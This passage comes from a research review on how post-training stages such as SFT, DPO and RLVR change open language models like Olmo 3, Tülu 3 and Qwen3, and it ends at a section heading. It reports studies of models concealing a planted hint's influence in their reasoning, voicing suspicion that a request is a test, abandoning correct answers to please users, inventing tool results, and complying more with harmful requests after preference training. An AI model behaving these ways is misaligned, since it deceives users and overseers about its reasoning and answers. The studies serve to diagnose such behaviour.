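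The correlation between how the study's probe ranked the possible answers and how the model ranked them also rose from 0.367 to 0.667.

Recall fell, however, when reinforcement learning started directly from the base model. With ten pairings in the prompt, Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero's recall dropped from 59.0% to 51.0% over 2,400 steps of training on code. So reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve this ability. The comparison doesn't show that RLVR must follow SFT and DPO to preserve recall, because the two experiments also used different base models and training data.

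The RL-Zero checkpoints also show that reusing one probe across checkpoints can exaggerate a change. A probe trained on the base model fell in accuracy from 0.864 to 0.714 on later checkpoints. When Ravulapalli and Chadha trained a new probe at each checkpoint, accuracy fell only to 0.792. About half of the first decline therefore came from the old probe fitting the later activations less well. A researcher who tracks a mechanism across stages needs to check for this before concluding that a stage weakened it.

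### Representations spread out under SFT and DPO, then contracted under RLVR

Some measurements do change differently at each stage. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed Tülu 3.1 8B, a version of Tülu 3 with a revised RLVR stage. They collected the final layer's activations at the last token of many texts and measured how many directions the activations varied along. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance along direction i, then

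effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective rank is 2 when two directions each have half the variance, and about 1.4 when one has 90% and the other 10%, because most of the variation then lies along a single direction.

In Tülu 3.1, effective rank rose steadily during SFT and DPO and then fell steadily during RLVR.

Li and colleagues connect the contraction to a narrower range of solutions. They tested the model on AMC 23, a set of competition math problems, using pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model did better than the DPO checkpoint at pass@16 but worse at pass@256. With few attempts, a model scores well mainly by finding its usual solution reliably, while with many attempts, rare successes also raise its score. For example, a model that solves a problem in 1% of independent attempts has a pass@16 of 15% and a pass@256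 of 92%.

The effective rank and the range of solutions changed during the same stage, but this is not evidence that one caused the other. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational. To test for a causal link, a researcher would have to change the effective rank directly and see whether the range of solutions changed too.

### Spoken evaluation awareness fell at DPO and rose again under RLVR

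Reasoning models sometimes write in their reasoning that a request may be a test. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the UK AI Security Institute found that Olmo 3.1 32B Think did this about twice as often as Olmo 3 32B Think. The newer model is the result of running the older one's RLVR stage for about three more weeks. Both have the same base model and the same SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning data. Longer RLVR is therefore the most likely cause, and the evidence is unusually strong for a comparison of two released models.

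On 444 harmful or adversarial requests, with eight responses to each, spoken awareness was common after SFT and dropped sharply at DPO. It then rose across ten RLVR checkpoints, by about 1.5 times on average and by 2 to 2.5 times on Fortress, the benchmark with the most realistic prompts. Some spoken awareness appeared before post-training. The rate was about 15% in the released base model but only about 1% at the last checkpoint of ordinary pretraining, before mid-training and long-context training.

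The SFT data offer a simple explanation for the high rate after SFT. On 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and DPO datasets, 21% of the SFT responses mentioned a possible test. The DPO data are harder to reconcile with the drop, because the chosen responses mentioned a possible test more often than the rejected ones (8% versus 1.6%).

A simplified version of DPO shows why this is puzzling. Suppose that the model controls only whether a response mentions a test, and that mentions in the chosen and rejected responses are independent. Let q₀ be the model's rate of mentions before DPO, q the rate that minimizes the DPO loss, and p_c and p_r the rates in the chosen and rejected responses. Then

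logit(q) = logit(q₀) + [logit(p_c) − logit(p_r)] / β

where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). Since p_c is larger than p_r, the rate should rise, however low both rates are compared with the SFT data. Yet it fell.

Real DPO changes the probability of whole responses, so some other difference between the chosen and rejected responses may have lowered the rate. The datasets also came from the recipe for the 7-billion-parameter model, while the checkpoints had 32 billion parameters. The rate dropped between the checkpoints before and after DPO, but the cause remains unknown.

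### Following and hiding a planted hint

In a case study, Dhoot tested whether four Olmo 3 checkpoints would follow a wrong answer planted in a question's metadata, and whether their written reasoning would admit it. The test used 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test, with 20 responses from each checkpoint. Dhoot kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least two of four attempts without a hint, to exclude those beyond its ability.

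The base model followed the hint in about 10% of responses. The rate nearly doubled after SFT, fell slightly after DPO, and fell again after RLVR to the lowest of the four checkpoints. After SFT, 43% of the responses that followed the hint concealed its influence. That share rose above 50% after DPO and changed little after RLVR. A smaller test on 60 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, showed broadly the same pattern.

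The model's reasoning also changed between SFT and DPO. After SFT, it often worked out the right answer, noted that the metadata gave a different one, and then chose the metadata's answer. After DPO, it more often altered a calculation or reinterpreted the question so that the planted answer seemed to follow.

The rise in concealment doesn't by itself prove that DPO taught the model to conceal more. Suppose 100 responses follow the hint after SFT, and 43 conceal it. If 15 of the 57 open responses then stop following the hint and nothing else changes, 43 of the remaining 85 conceal it, so the concealment rate rises to 51% with no additional concealed responses. Dhoot's reading of the reasoning suggests that more than this changed, but a full account requires tracking concealed responses as a share of all responses.

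The base model had the highest concealment rate, but for a different reason. In 85% of the cases labelled as concealment, it produced very long, often repetitive text that never addressed the metadata. In the rest, it wrote no reasoning or gave the answer before the reasoning. Part of the apparent fall in concealment at SFT therefore comes from the model learning to write a normal solution. The same problem can affect any comparison with a base model that has not learned the test's required format.

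### SFT habits that survive later stages

A late stage can also change how strongly a model shows a habit it learned in an earlier one. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied unintended habits that models learn from separate blocks of training data in *Chunky Post-Training*. One block of Tülu 3's SFT data contains mathematics problems written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and 65% of its responses use the Python tool sympy. Tülu 3 has no access to sympy, but it learned to write sympy code and invent the results.

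To test this, the researchers added LaTeX formatting to mathematics questions without changing their meaning. The final model's use of sympy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell. The habit persisted after RLVR on mathematics, even though that stage rewards correct answers.

Murray and colleagues also measured three habits at the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of the 8-billion-parameter model:

- giving short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian
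- writing code without an introduction when the prompt contains the phrase "Write a Python function"
- using a particular style of solution when a mathematics question has an elaborate setting

For each one, the researchers compared the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts with its behaviour on the same prompts plus the trigger. DPO and RLVR did not remove the habits. They sometimes strengthened them and sometimes weakened them, and the researchers found no rule that predicted the changes.

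The researchers studied another habit, ending certain mathematics answers with "I hope it is correct". This phrase appeared in more than 100,000 SFT examples. When they trained models without it in the SFT data, the models never used it on the test questions. This shows that the phrase came from those examples, not from pretraining. Comparing the base and SFT checkpoints could have shown only that the habit appeared during SFT.

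### Starting the same stage from a different checkpoint

In all of these cases, comparing neighbouring checkpoints shows when a change occurred within one training run, but not what the stage would have done from another starting point. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of the starting point by applying online DPO to Apertus 1.5 8B both before and after RLVR. They used IFEval and Multi-IF, which test how well a model follows precise instructions.

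| Checkpoint | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| SFT, then online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| SFT, then RLVR, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Online DPO improved IFEval scores by 5.9 points directly after SFT but by 3.8 points after RLVR. On Multi-IF, the gains were 7.4 and 1.5 points. The DPO run directly after SFT used eight responses per prompt, while the other used 12. This probably doesn't explain the pattern, because the run with fewer responses had the larger gains. Higher starting scores also leave less room for improvement.

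The same results show why the gain at a stage can differ from the loss caused by skipping it. RLVR raised IFEval by 5.6 points in the released sequence, but the model that skipped RLVR and went straight to online DPO ended only 3.5 points below the full recipe. On Multi-IF, RLVR raised the score by 9.0 points, while skipping it lowered the final score by 3.1. DPO could supply much of the improvement that appears at the RLVR stage in the released sequence.

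A stage's name is not enough to predict its effect either. Starting from the same SFT checkpoint, DPO on prepared pairs left IFEval almost unchanged at 80.0 and raised Multi-IF to only 77.2.

A change during a stage can even come from an implementation mistake. When Xu and colleagues first applied SDPO to the 70-billion-parameter Apertus, the model's mathematics performance declined, so they left the stage out of the release. They later traced the decline to tokenizer settings that differed between the DPO and SDPO runs. With matching settings, SDPO trained stably and left most abilities unchanged. Comparing checkpoints from before and after the faulty run would have correctly placed the decline in the SDPO stage, even though the method itself did not cause it.

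Apertus and OLMo 2 differ in base model, data and form of DPO as well as in stage order, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of order. Isolating it would require training the same base model on the same stages in both orders, with several runs of each to measure chance variation.

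## Does the training method or the training data explain a stage's effect?

Every training stage combines a method with a dataset, and comparing the checkpoints before and after a stage can't separate their effects. Separating them requires extra training runs that keep the method and change the data, or the reverse. Published checkpoints can show that a behaviour appeared at DPO in an open model. Concluding from this that DPO probably caused the same behaviour in a model whose developer disclosed little more than the use of DPO assumes that the method has the same effect whatever data it runs on.

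### Sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3 and Tülu 3

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments on sycophantic agreement, the tendency to give up a correct answer because the user objects. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then objected to each answer, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or claiming that a textbook disagreed. The sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones, averaged over 11 objections that did not suggest another answer.

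In Olmo 3 7B Instruct, the rate rose from 12.5% after SFT to 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after RLVR. DPO alone does not seem to explain this increase, because Tülu 3 8B went through the same stages in the same order and its rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0% and then 5.3%.

The two models trained on different kinds of preference pairs. Almost half of Olmo 3's 260,000 pairs come from delta learning, which takes every chosen response from a strong model and every rejected response from a weak one. Here the two were Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B. For most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models. Tülu 3's pairs all come from a similar judging process. Blank and colleagues reran DPO from both SFT checkpoints with different pairs:

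| Starting checkpoint | Preference pairs | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B SFT | None | 12.5% |
| | Official mixture | 31.6% |
| | Delta-learning pairs only | 38.1% |
| | GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| | Delta-learning pairs, labels swapped | 0.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | None | 11.4% |
| | Official pairs | 7.0% |
| | Tülu 3 prompts, delta-learning responses | 27.0% |
| | Olmo 3's official mixture | 28.6% |

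Tülu 3 also became more sycophantic when trained on the delta-learning responses. Swapping the labels in Olmo 3 almost eliminated the sycophancy, even though the prompts, responses and algorithm stayed the same. The swap also made the model worse overall, because it taught the model to prefer the weaker teacher's responses. Accuracy on the full question set fell from 56.3% to 39.3%.

Final chat models vary just as widely. The rate ranged from 0.6% to 13.6% in four Qwen3 models and was 46.4% in OLMo 2 7B. It was 44.9% in Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B but 5.3% in Tülu 3, which started from the same base model.

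### How neutral pairs can transfer the trait

Olmo 3's preference data contain almost no examples of the behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs are multi-turn conversations, and only 11 pairs involve a user correcting a fact. In those 11, the chosen and rejected responses both do what the user asks and differ only in quality. The data do not favour agreement in general either. An AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time.

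Blank and colleagues explain the transfer through the DPO loss. Suppose model C writes every chosen response and model R every rejected one. Telling chosen from rejected then means telling C's writing from R's, and the best evidence for this is the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to a response y. The standard DPO loss is lowest when the trained model π and the reference model π₀ satisfy

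π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · [p_C(y)/p_R(y)]^(1/β)

A response therefore becomes more likely if C writes it more often than R does, even if both write it rarely. Qwen3 32B gave up correct answers in only 13.6% of cases, but this was more than 20 times the rate of Qwen3 0.6B. The student trained on their responses did so in 38.1% of cases, well above either teacher's rate.

To test the explanation, Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on responses from different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Chosen responses from a sycophantic teacher did not always make the student more sycophantic. OLMo 2 32B gave way in 27.1% of cases, twice as often as Qwen3 32B, but when it wrote the chosen responses and the even more sycophantic OLMo 2 7B wrote the rejected ones, the student's rate fell slightly, to 11.9%.

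The ratio can't be the whole explanation, though. Qwen3 14B was slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B, so the ratio gives no reason to expect more sycophancy when the larger model writes the chosen responses. Yet that student's sycophancy rate rose to 24.5%, and reversing the teachers lowered it to 6.6%. Some other difference between large and small models probably contributes. The formula also applies most directly to responses like those in the training data, where users rarely object, so it does not explain why a preference learned from ordinary responses should carry over to answers under pressure.

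The effect came from the dataset as a whole. Training on 10,000 random delta-learning pairs raised the rate only to 14.3%, while 75,000 pairs raised it to 31.1%, about the official model's level. Removing up to 60,000 pairs that a data-attribution method had linked to the behaviour did not reduce the rate. The developer would therefore not have foreseen the effect by reading individual pairs, and an outsider who knew only that the recipe included DPO would have had even less information.

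### The stage that gets the blame depends on the measure

Other tests of sycophancy point to different stages of the same model. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, applied three published benchmarks to the checkpoints of Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face. The first two rows of this table for Olmo 3 7B come from Blank and colleagues, and the others from Yang and colleagues:

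| Measure of sycophancy (%) | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user suggests no alternative | – | 12.5 | 31.6 | 33.0 |
| Gives up a correct answer when the user names a wrong one | – | 97.5 | 96.7 | 94.5 |
| Gives up a correct answer in mathematics or medicine | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
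| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

The large increase at DPO appears only in the first row. When the user names a specific wrong answer, the SFT model already gives in almost every time, so there is little room for an increase. Most of the rise in flattering advice occurs at SFT, while the largest rise in agreement with opinions occurs at RLVR. In Tülu 3, RLVR raised agreement with opinions by only 1.5 points, compared with 11.7 in Olmo 3.

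Across three models and three benchmarks, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining and SFT establish most of the sycophancy. They measured how strongly each dataset activated a direction associated with sycophancy inside the models. Average activation was similar for SFT and preference data in two of the three models, but Olmo 3's SFT stage used about 17 times as many examples as its preference stage.

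That comparison is weak evidence about DPO, which learns from the difference between two responses. In the label-swapping experiment, the same responses gave rates of 38.1% and 0.6% depending on which were labelled as chosen, although the average over all the text was identical. The benchmark results are better evidence, and show that "sycophancy" covers several behaviours with different training histories. Yang and colleagues also caution that other models wrote much of the SFT data, so those models' preference training may have influenced the result.

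Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* found that training Llama models on public preference data, mainly Olmo 3's, left their overall sycophancy about the same. But the training made the models more likely to praise users who asked pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics.

### Tracing a loss of safety to preference pairs

Researchers have traced some other effects of DPO to a much smaller part of the data. OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests after SFT, but after DPO it often complied if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* looked for the preference pairs responsible.

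They collected prompts that the SFT model refused and the DPO model answered. They ran both responses through the SFT model and took the difference between their average activations as the direction of the behaviour change. They did the same with the chosen and rejected responses in each preference pair, then ranked the pairs by how closely their directions matched the first one. In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a questionable request and the rejected response refused.

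Further DPO runs started from the same SFT checkpoint but used edited data. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs reduced harmful responses by 63%, and swapping the labels on those pairs reduced them by 78%. Twenty models had written the responses in the dataset, and leaving out responses from the four that contributed most to the problem reduced harmful responses by 84%. The method was DPO every time, so most of this effect depended on a minority of the data.

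Olmo 3's preference data had a similar problem. Goodfire traced part of the model's increased compliance with harmful requests to preference pairs that favoured compliance, often when the request was framed as fiction (Ai2, 2026). Llama models trained on public preference data also became more compliant, so the effect was not specific to Olmo's base model. Knowing that a closed recipe used one of these datasets would therefore give an outsider more reason to expect the same change than knowing only that it used DPO.

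Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, measured which values Olmo 3 7B Instruct expressed at each stage. Safety-related values became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO. To test whether the preference data could predict the changes during DPO, they took the difference in activations between responses in that data and measured how far it pointed along a direction for each value. The Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.741, where 1 would mean the prediction ranked every value correctly.

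This prediction required no DPO run, which suggests that the preference data already contained much of the information about how the model would change. But Sun and colleagues found that most of the change in values came from the model refusing less often. Their method may therefore have predicted one general shift towards compliance instead of many separate changes in values.

### Output diversity under two sets of data

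Changing the training data can also shift a change in the model from one stage to another. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compared the Think, Instruct and RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks. The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning by the average distance between their embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a text).

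The Think model lost 62% of the base model's diversity at SFT and another 4% at DPO, then regained 4% at RLVR. The Instruct model's reported losses were 38% at SFT, 23% at DPO and 5% at RLVR. Two reasoning models wrote the Think model's SFT responses, while the Instruct data came from a wider range of sources. The study suggests that the Think model lost more at SFT because its data came from a narrower range of sources.

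The contrast is even greater when each SFT run is measured against its starting checkpoint. Instruct SFT started from the Think SFT model, which had 38% of the base model's diversity, and ended with 62%. Think SFT therefore reduced diversity by 62 percentage points, while Instruct SFT increased it by 24. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the data, because Think SFT started from a base model and Instruct SFT from a model that had already lost much of its diversity.

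DPO may have removed less diversity from the Think model because SFT had left less to remove. The DPO stages also used different preference data, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the starting point. Suppressing the Think model's reasoning did not make its answers more diverse, so reasoning before answering does not explain the difference.

Think and Instruct differed much less in their final diversity than in the paths they took to it, keeping 38% and 34% of the base model's diversity. RL-Zero, which skipped SFT and DPO, kept 93%. Knowing that a recipe included SFT and DPO may therefore help predict a loss of diversity in the final model, but it doesn't show which stage caused most of the loss. The reward had a smaller effect, with RL-Zero models keeping 99% of the base model's diversity when trained to follow instructions and 88% when trained on code.

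Diversity falls partly because the model makes fewer mistakes, and wrong answers differ from one another. Among correct responses alone, 83% of the loss of diversity remained on a test of instruction following, but less than 10% on HumanEval, a programming test. The same stage can therefore narrow a model's range of good answers on one task while mostly removing errors on another.

### Changing the method on the same problems

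The training method also seems to matter. Blank and colleagues applied SFT to only the chosen responses in Olmo 3's preference data. The sycophancy rate rose from 12.5% to 21.3%, less than half the increase from DPO. Six other methods that learn from both good and bad responses gave rates of 32.4% to 44.5%. The contrast between good and bad responses seems to have caused much of the transfer, and the effect was not specific to DPO's loss.

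*Scalpel vs. Hammer* (Rajani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT and GRPO by training OLMo 2 7B Instruct with each method on the same mathematics problems. SFT produced larger gains on MATH-500, a mathematics test, but larger losses on several tests of general knowledge, including MMLU. It also changed the weights more, especially in the middle layers, and shifted the model's output probabilities more, and earlier in training.

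The team suspected that changes to the middle MLP layers, which other research had linked to factual knowledge, caused the losses. Freezing those layers during SFT raised the GPQA score above the starting model's, but other scores remained poor, so the experiment did not confirm the explanation.

SFT and GRPO used the same problems but different training text. During SFT, the model imitated solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, while GRPO trained it on its own attempts. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own correct answers leaves most stored weights unchanged, so the source of the text could explain part of the difference.

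The learning rate was also about 50 times higher for SFT, because GRPO became unstable at higher rates and the model learned little from SFT at lower ones. Rajani and colleagues acknowledge this confound. The starting model had already been through RLVR, and the comparison used only one random seed. The comparison shows the effects of the two methods at settings where each worked well, but not how much of the difference came from the loss function.

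*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) provides a more closely matched comparison, between GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model writes several attempts at each problem, and SFT then trains it on the successful ones. Like GRPO, this trains the model on its own writing. On the same carefully selected prompts, GRPO reached 77.8% accuracy, 10.9 percentage points higher than rejection-sampling fine-tuning (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 15.1).

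Repeating the cycle of sampling and fine-tuning reduced GRPO's lead to 7.7 points. When the selected prompts were used for training, GRPO led by 3.0 points on problems unlike the training set, but the interval from −2.5 to 8.5 includes zero. Changing the prompts had less effect than changing the method in this experiment. GRPO scored 4.4 points higher when trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems than on easy ones alone, and using the selected prompts brought no further gain.

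### What the name of a stage predicts

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe preference training in a way that separates the roles of method and data. If the reward is a sum of scores for independent concepts, the ideal trained model satisfies

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + (1/β) Σ log c_i(y) + constant

where c_i(y) is high when response y expresses a concept that the preferences favour. The method determines the form of the equation and the strength β. The data determine which concepts get high scores, and the earlier stages determine the starting model π₀. Real concepts overlap and real training stops before reaching the ideal, so the equation is a guide to what matters rather than a forecast.

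To test how easily the data could change the outcome, Bhalla and colleagues rewrote responses for 5% of the prompts in the SFT data and added new preference pairs for 5% of the DPO prompts. Depending on the rewritten text, the same training methods made a Llama model more cheerful, formal, overconfident or eager to avoid conflict, or made it start mentioning goblins.

From the name "DPO", we can therefore predict only that the model will probably become more like the chosen responses in the ways that consistently distinguish them from the rejected ones, including ways the developer did not intend. We can't infer what those differences are, or whether sycophancy, refusals or diversity will rise or fall. SFT should move the model towards its example responses, often with large weight changes if they are unlike the model's own writing. RLVR favours behaviour that the model can already produce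 and that earns reward, but the same behaviour may increase a lot in one recipe and barely at all in another. Even these predictions depend on details missing from the names, such as the loss variant, which affected leverage more than the dataset did in Shiromani's DPO experiments.

A stronger inference about a closed recipe would require seeing the same change when the same method is run on several datasets. It would also require controlling the starting checkpoint. For example, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* usually trained every stage before the last on data balanced between two groups' values, so most models entered the final stage without a strong preference for either group. A preference that appeared in that stage was therefore unlikely to be left over from an earlier one.

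Claims about mechanisms need this kind of test as much as claims about behaviour do. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studied models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour, and measured how easily interpretability tools could reveal it. Replacing the process that generated the training data made the behaviour harder to find under all three training procedures, and changed how the procedures ranked. How easily the tools could reveal the behaviour therefore depended on the data as well as the method, so an internal trace associated with DPO on one dataset may be weaker or absent on another.

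## What do technical reports allow a researcher to infer?

A developer that keeps its stage checkpoints private may still describe its post-training in a technical report. A researcher can learn from a good description which methods the developer used, whose writing the model imitated, what the training rewarded and in what order the stages ran. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a useful test case because Alibaba's Qwen team described each stage but published none of the checkpoints between them.

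### Four stages for two models

Qwen3 came out in eight sizes, from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. Only the two flagships, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, went through the full four-stage recipe. (The second name means that the model has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion of them for each token.)

Post-training began with SFT on long reasoning traces. QwQ-32B, an older Alibaba reasoning model, generated several responses to each problem, and the Qwen team removed those with wrong answers, heavy repetition or signs of guessing. They kept this stage small to teach basic patterns of reasoning without limiting what reinforcement learning could do next.

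The flagships then went through RLVR with GRPO on 3,995 problems chosen to be as hard as possible while still learnable. Over 170 training steps, the larger flagship's score on AIME'24, the 2024 edition of the competition mathematics test, rose from 70.1 to 85.1.

After this, the team used SFT again so that one model could either reason at length or answer directly. Users switch between these modes with the flags /think and /no_think. The model itself generated the long-reasoning examples for this stage, while the direct answers covered coding, creative writing, translation and other tasks. The recipe ended with general reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. Some rewards came from fixed rules, some from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an older chat model that compared responses with a reference answer, and others from a reward model trained on human preferences.

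The team did not publish the training text, the 3,995 problems, the number of SFT examples or most of the settings. For example, they recommend large batches and many attempts per problem for the reasoning stage but give no numbers. Alibaba released base versions of the six smaller models but not of either flagship, so outsiders can compare base and chat weights only for the smaller models, which had a different kind of post-training.

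### The smaller models had no reinforcement learning of their own

The six smaller models were distilled from larger ones, first by training on responses the larger models generated in both modes, then by on-policy distillation from Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. Their recipe includes no reinforcement learning.

Suppose a researcher compares Qwen3-8B with its base model and finds a chat-only feature that makes the model check its work. The researcher can't attribute this feature to reinforcement learning performed on Qwen3-8B, because the published recipe contains none. The feature may have come from imitating the teachers' responses or from matching their probabilities, or it may have existed in the base model in a weaker form.

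Reinforcement learning could still have had an indirect effect, since both flagships went through it before they became teachers. But the flagships had also been trained to imitate QwQ-32B and on a large set of curated answers, so a behaviour they passed on need not have come from their own reinforcement learning. To test for an indirect effect, a researcher would have to distil one student from a flagship before reinforcement learning and another from the same flagship afterwards, but the necessary checkpoints are not public. Even a student that acquired the teacher's behaviour might produce it with a different mechanism, because distillation trains the student to match the teacher's outputs, not its activations.

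The report does describe a reinforcement learning run on the 8-billion-parameter model, which a reader could mistake for part of the recipe. It was an experiment on mathematics and coding problems. The team took a checkpoint that had already imitated teacher responses and continued its training in two ways:

| Training | AIME'24 average | AIME'24 pass@64 | AIME'25 average | AIME'25 pass@64 | GPU hours |
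|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 55.0 | 90.0 | 42.8 | 83.3 | – |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 90.0 | 55.5 | 83.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 93.3 | 65.5 | 86.7 | 1,800 |

The Qwen team concluded from the pass@64 scores that distillation increased the model's potential for reasoning, while reinforcement learning did not. This evidence is weak because each year's test has 30 problems, so each rise amounts to one more solved problem. The gaps in average scores are much larger. The released Qwen3-8B scored 76.0 on AIME'24, which fits the distilled version better than the reinforcement learning version.

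The difference between the two recipes also affects how to interpret some experiments on Qwen3 models. Even if Chen and colleagues started from the chat release of Qwen3-1.7B, that model had no reinforcement learning of its own, although its teachers' reinforcement learning may have influenced it. The two Qwen3 models that generated Olmo 3's delta-learning pairs differ in post-training as well as size, so a trait the student learns from the contrast between them can't be attributed to size alone.

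A researcher also has to check which release the report covers. Alibaba published revised versions of several Qwen3 models in July 2025, two months after the report, and the original recipe may not apply to them.

### What the scores after each stage add

For Qwen3-32B, the Qwen team also published test scores from the end of each of the last three stages. These are some of the results in long-reasoning mode:

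| Test | After reasoning RLVR | After mode fusion | After general reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| CounterFactQA (noticing false premises) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| AIME'24 (mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |

Instruction following improved during both of the later stages, so general reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the improvement. But the scores don't show what changed inside the model. The long-reasoning examples for mode fusion came from the model itself, so they are an unlikely source of the 10.9-point gain on CounterFactQA. Perhaps the direct-answer examples improved both modes. A researcher can test whether the two modes share a mechanism for detecting false premises in the finished model, but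 would need the checkpoints to find out when they began to share it.

The table also starts after the initial SFT, so a researcher can't use it to measure that stage's effect. The larger flagship scored 70.1 on AIME'24 when reinforcement learning began, but without a score for the base model, there is no way to tell how much of that came from SFT.

The team suggests that training on a broader range of tasks caused the decline in mathematics. They averaged 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems, which limits the standard error from sampling to about 0.9 points per score. The total fall of 2.4 points is therefore probably real for these checkpoints. However, the larger flagship scored 85.7 at the end of post-training, slightly more than the 85.1 it had reached during RLVR, so the same stages did not clearly harm it. Without repeated runs, we cannot tell whether the smaller flagship's fall was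 typical.

Developers' own statements about causes need checking too. The Qwen team writes that mode fusion gave the model the ability to answer from a chain of reasoning that the user has cut short, even though it was never explicitly trained to do this. But they report no comparable test from before mode fusion, so the model may already have had the ability.

### Ruling a stage out and crediting one

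A recipe usually gives stronger evidence that a stage did not produce a mechanism than that it did. If the list of stages is complete and does not include DPO, then DPO on that model did not produce the mechanism. To conclude that a particular stage did, a researcher has to rule out everything else, including pretraining and combinations of stages. A Qwen3 flagship has at least five candidates, pretraining and four post-training stages. If all five seemed equally likely, ruling out one would raise the probability of each of the others only from 20% to 25%.

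Ruling out a stage does not rule out indirect influence. The Qwen3 recipe has no DPO stage, but human preferences still shaped the flagship models through the reward model, and the older models that wrote or judged the training text may have gone through DPO.

The inference also fails if the list is incomplete, and even careful readers can disagree about what a list contains. Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) gave Alibaba credit for disclosing all its stages, but their *Alibaba Transparency Report* counts two post-training stages. It apparently treats the team's two stated aims, control over thinking and distillation, as stages. Elsewhere, the report lists all four stages of the flagship recipe.

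A mechanism is easier to trace to a stage that introduced something no earlier stage could have taught. The flags /think and /no_think first appear in mode fusion, so a component of Qwen3-32B that responds specifically to them probably learned to do so during mode fusion or during general reinforcement learning, which raised the score for switching modes correctly from 88.7 to 98.9. But the component itself could be older, because an existing circuit for following format instructions might have learned to respond to the two new strings.

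Each kind of disclosure supports one inference and makes another one tempting:

| Disclosure | In the Qwen3 report? | What a researcher can infer | What still does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of stages | Yes | Training of an unlisted kind did not act on this model, if the list is complete | A particular listed stage produced the mechanism |
| Order of stages | Yes | Which stages could have built on or reversed the effects of others | What a stage would have done in another position |
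| Teacher | Yes, though not which of two flagships taught each small model | The teacher's habits are a possible source of the student's | The student uses the same internal mechanism as the teacher |
| Source of the data | Partly | Whether people, another model or the model itself wrote the text | The text contained the behaviour |
| The data | No | Whether the behaviour or its trigger appeared in training | Those examples caused the behaviour |
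| Hyperparameters | Very few | How to approximate the stage, given the data and starting weights | The size or direction of the weight change without a rerun |
| Scores after each stage | For one flagship, after three stages | When a test score changed in this run | When the mechanism behind the score formed |
| Stage checkpoints | No | When the mechanism first became measurable | Whether the method or the data was responsible, or whether a second run would agree |

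The missing data and checkpoints have already led some researchers to use other models. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning affects factual errors, switched from Qwen3 to Olmo 3 7B for this reason. After DPO, Olmo made more claims that the evidence supported but also refused more often. After RLVR, the share of its claims that were supported rose further. The researchers then applied SFT alone to the base model, using responses they had rewritten to fit what it already knew, and the resulting model had a higher share of supported claims than any official checkpoint. If Olmo's recipe were secret, high factual accuracy in the finished model would therefore be poor evidence of preference training or reinforcement learning.

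### Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Solar Open 2

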